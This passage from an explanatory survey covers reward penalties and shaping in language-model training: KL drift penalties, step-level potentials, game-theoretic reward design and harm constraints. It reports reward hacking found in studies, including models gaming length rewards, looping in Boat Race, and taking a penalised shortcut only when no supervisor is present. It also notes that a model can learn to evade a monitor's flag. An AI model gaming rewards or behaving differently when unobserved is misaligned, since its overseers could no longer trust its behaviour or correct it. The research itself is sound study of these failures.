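The loss measures how much harm the last action did, from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is a step size. The rule is nearly the update for a Lagrange multiplier, and it keeps the long-run average loss at or below α if a high enough weight makes the agent safe. Someone must recognise the harm after each action, so the rule cannot correct for side effects that nobody notices.

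## Penalties and shaping in language model training

Much of the recent work on added reward terms concerns language models, whose developers can rarely write down exactly what makes a response good. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding the token gives the next state, so only the model's choices are random. The reward usually arrives at the end of the response, and the discount factor γ is usually 1.

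A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then to imitate example responses. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model's own responses. For maths or code, a program can check the answer or run tests. For open-ended tasks, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

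### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The aim is to keep the text fluent while the reward goes up. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the penalty weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities π are from the reference probabilities π_ref:

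KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The penalty is zero when the trained model and the reference model are identical and positive otherwise. It is a soft constraint, because the trained model can move away from the reference model as long as the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty is meant to change the optimal policy.

To find the new optimum, define a policy

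π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

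Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are good and receive a reward of 1, while the other 90% are poor and receive a reward of 0.

| Penalty weight β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.99 |

The two answers become equally likely when their rewards differ by β × log 9, or about 2.2β. At β = 0.5 the required difference is about 1.1, slightly more than the actual difference of 1, so the good answer is still less likely than the other.

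With a fixed penalty per crossing, the flower-bed robot either always crossed or never did. The drift penalty produces a mixture of options because it depends on the model's own probabilities. The formula for this mixture is the same as for the robot that chose its route at random, with β as the temperature and each option weighted by its reference probability.

The penalty offers limited protection against reward hacking. Suppose the reference model produces a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point higher than every other response. The optimal policy gives this response about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

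### Potentials for reasoning steps

A reward for the final answer does not show which steps of a long solution helped. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, reward individual steps with a potential. They cut each solution to a maths problem into 8 or 16 segments, at points where the model is unsure of the next token. At each boundary they make the model answer immediately, several times over, and use the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. The shaping reward for segment k is

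γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)

They multiply this by 0.3 and add it to the reward for a correct final answer. The factor γ_k falls from near 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

This does not meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem, which requires the task's own discount factor throughout. Over K segments, the shaping rewards add up to

Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀) − Σ (1 − γ_k) Φ(s_{k+1})

The last sum is a length penalty that does not cancel. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the original policy, and they intend this because they consider long-winded solutions a fault. Their formula also does not set the final potential Φ(s_K) to 0, and the potential changes as the model learns.

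Instead of policy invariance, they prove that every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one if the shaping weight is below 0.5. The most accurate policy may still not have the highest average score. For example, when a solution is a single segment that raises the potential from 0 to 1, a very short correct solution scores 1.3 and a long one 1.27. If wrong solutions score 0, a model that gives very short solutions and is right 64% of the time averages 0.832, while a model that gives long ones and is right 65% of the time averages 0.826.

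On five maths benchmarks, three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters were about 3 percentage points more accurate than with GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. The length penalty has to be mild, though. When the researchers let γ_k fall to 0.7, performance collapsed because the model cut its reasoning short. At that value, a long segment that raised the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 received a reward of 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01, so the model was penalized for real progress.

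They also criticise an earlier method, MRT, which rewards a segment according to the gap between the final result and the current potential. MRT does not penalise drops in the potential, so the model could gain reward by lowering the potential and then raising it again, much as the bicycle agent gained reward by riding in circles. Late in training, MRT's potential fell between segments more often than SHAPE's, but this alone does not show that the model was exploiting the reward.

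Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does claim policy invariance, for a small network that gives each response an extra score. Chu writes the score as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. With γ = 1, the sum is

Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

The total shaping reward depends on the policy, contrary to the proof. It is determined by the first and last states, and the last state is the finished response, which the policy chooses. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and final potentials of 0 and 1, Chu's shaping weight of 0.3 raises the second response's score to 1.1, above the first. Setting every final potential to 0 would repair the proof, but all responses to a prompt would then get the same extra score, and the model would learn nothing from it.

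Chu's method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark from 84.3% with GRPO alone to 90.8%. This suggests that a second reward learned from preference data can help, but it is not evidence for policy-preserving shaping.

### Shaping as a game between designer and model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, deliberately change the optimum. They treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower makes the best response. The designer leads by assigning each response a reward between 0 and a bound B, and the model follows by adopting π*, the optimal policy under the drift penalty. Because the designer can predict π* from the formula, the designer may do better by giving the model a reward that differs from what the user values.

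In their example, the reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2, respectively. If the designer uses these values as the reward, with β = 1, the neutral share rises to 23% and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If the designer exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69% and the user's average rises to 1.69.

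The general solution follows from how the user's average value U responds to the reward. Write u(y) for the value of response y to the user. Raising the reward r(y) slightly changes U at the rate

π(y) × (u(y) − U) / β

This is positive for responses better than average and negative for the rest. The designer should therefore give the maximum reward, B, to every response above a cutoff and 0 to every response below it. The cutoff is the average value the model reaches when trained on the resulting reward. In the example it is 1.69, which lies between 1 and 2, so rewards of 0 and 3 are the best possible for B = 3.

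With only two responses, the designer could have gotten the same result by keeping the true values and lowering β to 1/3. The method is more useful when there are many possible responses, because the cutoff adapts to each prompt. But it gives a response just above the cutoff the same reward as the best one, and a small error in the estimated value can change a response's reward from 0 to B. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use a smoother version in practice.

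They tested it only on models with fixed weights, using the shaped reward to steer the choice of tokens during generation, so whether the method also helps in training remains open. Average reward was higher than without shaping in every setting they report, for instance 3.40 instead of 3.26. GPT-4 judged the responses at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in 67% of comparisons, but this figure counts ties as successes, so even two identical systems would score above 50%.

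### A separate limit on harm

Developers can also state harm as a constraint. Safe RLHF, a well-known method of this kind, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses the Lagrangian method to keep average harm within a limit. With a drift penalty, the best policy for a given multiplier λ is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β)

where c(y) is the cost, or harm, of response y.

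The drift penalty makes an intermediate limit easier to reach than it was for the flower-bed robot. Suppose the reference model gives a helpful but risky answer half the time and refuses the other half. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and both are 0 for a refusal. With β = 0.5 and no limit, the optimal policy gives the risky answer 88% of the time. A multiplier of 1.69 on the cost lowers this to 20%.

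A fixed penalty of 1.69 would therefore work here too, if the developer could find it. As with any limit on an average, the model could still be harmful on a few prompts.

### Stacked penalties and surface features

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) to write social media posts about news articles. Posts earned more reward when they resembled past posts that had done well on Bluesky. In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After 100 steps, all eight posts in a group were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link. Further training could not correct this, because it compared the posts within a group and none scored above the average.

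The pair added penalties for echoing the prompt, similar posts, repeated phrases, suspicious patterns and empty responses. Each penalty subtracted between 0.1 and 0.3, while ordinary rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The model fell back on echoing simple text and eventually repeated its own instructions. A rough calculation shows why penalties might have this effect. If a creative post earns 0.5 but has an even chance of losing 0.85 in penalties, it averages 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 a dull post earns without risk.

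Krishnan and Evans then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. They also reworded the instructions, which may have contributed to the recovery. They advise that the combined maximum penalty should not exceed half of a typical positive reward. This advice seems sensible, but they base it on watching training runs, not on a controlled test. The paper is also inconsistent about the combined maximum, giving it as 0.85 before the cut in one sentence and after the cut in another.

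A reward for good style can interfere with the task in a similar way. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on the response's length and its number of citations and legal terms. They instructed the model to finish with its answer, but the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, or even present. They tested the model on 320 questions.

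| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, so the model wrote up to the limit and was cut off before giving its answer. The roughly 35 answers it did give after training showed no clear sign that it had become worse at law, but they were too few to be sure.

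Sahoo and Shenk present a proof that never answering is the optimal policy. The proof assumes that style and length do not depend on whether the response contains an answer, so it mainly shows that leaving the answer out does not lower the reward. Leaving it out increased the reward because of the token limit. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length, but did not test either change. They also did not test a higher token limit, which would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering. All the results come from one model and one training run.

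The drift penalty was active throughout, with β = 0.02. The formula for π* at this β implies that a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. This is only a rough guide, because their version of GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but a penalty this weak cannot do much to keep the model near its starting point.

### Language models in safety grid worlds

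The reward in both of those experiments was plainly crude. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small environments with a more carefully designed mismatch between the reward and the designer's goal. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 test suite, so that language models could act in them through text. In some of these worlds, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wants.

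In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a square where the agent is penalized only if a supervisor is present. The hidden reward includes the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for entering certain squares in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one of them.

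Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on the observed reward using GRPO. Before training, all the models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two.

| Environment | Model size | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |
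| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |

The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two worlds stopped before training had fully converged, to save computation. The larger model still had the problem when they stopped.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. They argue that the models interpret the grid well enough to immediately find a trick that earns reward, but then never try anything else. They tried giving credit for individual steps, telling the model to explore, showing it 10 past steps instead of 2, and rewarding randomness. None of these closed the gap, and a larger bonus for randomness made the output incoherent.

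Their own results suggest a simpler explanation, that the observed reward favours the wrong policy or barely distinguishes it from the right one. Better exploration cannot fix that. In Boat Race, the trained models earned an observed reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model tested separately without training, completed laps and earned 24, so a trained model that discovered laps would have gained little by switching to them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the longer route when the supervisor is absent.

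Poor exploration is a more convincing explanation in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent loses 1 point per step and must reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. The penalty per step was meant to encourage short routes, but the smaller models learned to walk straight into the water because they lost fewer points that way than by wandering around without finding the goal. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

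### Penalties written during training

A developer who cannot foresee such tricks might penalise them as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published a method for this in October 2026, called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring responses and can add one new penalty to a list, described in a sentence or two. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

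r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that the response triggers)

where x is the prompt. The system drops a penalty once no response in a sample triggers it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. "Late" in the table means the average over steps 150 to 200.

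| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the quality of the output fell. About 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The method found 20 bad habits in the counselling replies. Replies averaged more than four of these habits when the model was trained without penalties, compared with fewer than two when it was trained with them.

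The comparison used one training run per condition, but the gains are large enough to take seriously. The language model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmark responses, which could have favoured the method. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rescore the counselling conversations, and both sets of scores showed a similar or larger advantage.

They also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses in which the preferred one triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one, then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model without penalties, quality again rose and then fell. Their method found mostly different penalties with the new reward model, so correcting the known faults had not made it safe to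 optimise.

With the penalties, quality also fell slightly, from its best of 3.92 to 3.80 at the last step in counselling, and from 62.1 to 60.5 in stories. The list of penalties tends to grow because common habits never disappear completely, and its entries can overlap. A separate check is supposed to reject duplicates, but 5 of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations of why an exercise or symptom matters, which some patients may want. If three of these penalties are active at once, a single explanation can be penalized by 1.5 instead of 0.5, a milder form of the stacking that Krishnan and Evans encountered.

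More generally, penalising whatever a monitor flags carries the risk that a model learns to avoid the flag and not the behaviour.

The method also cannot act on a habit until it appears in several responses. A habit present in 1% of responses has only about a 4% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 32. This delay is tolerable for a verbal tic, but a counselling model that gave dangerous advice to one patient in a hundred could do so for many training steps before an item on the list covered it.
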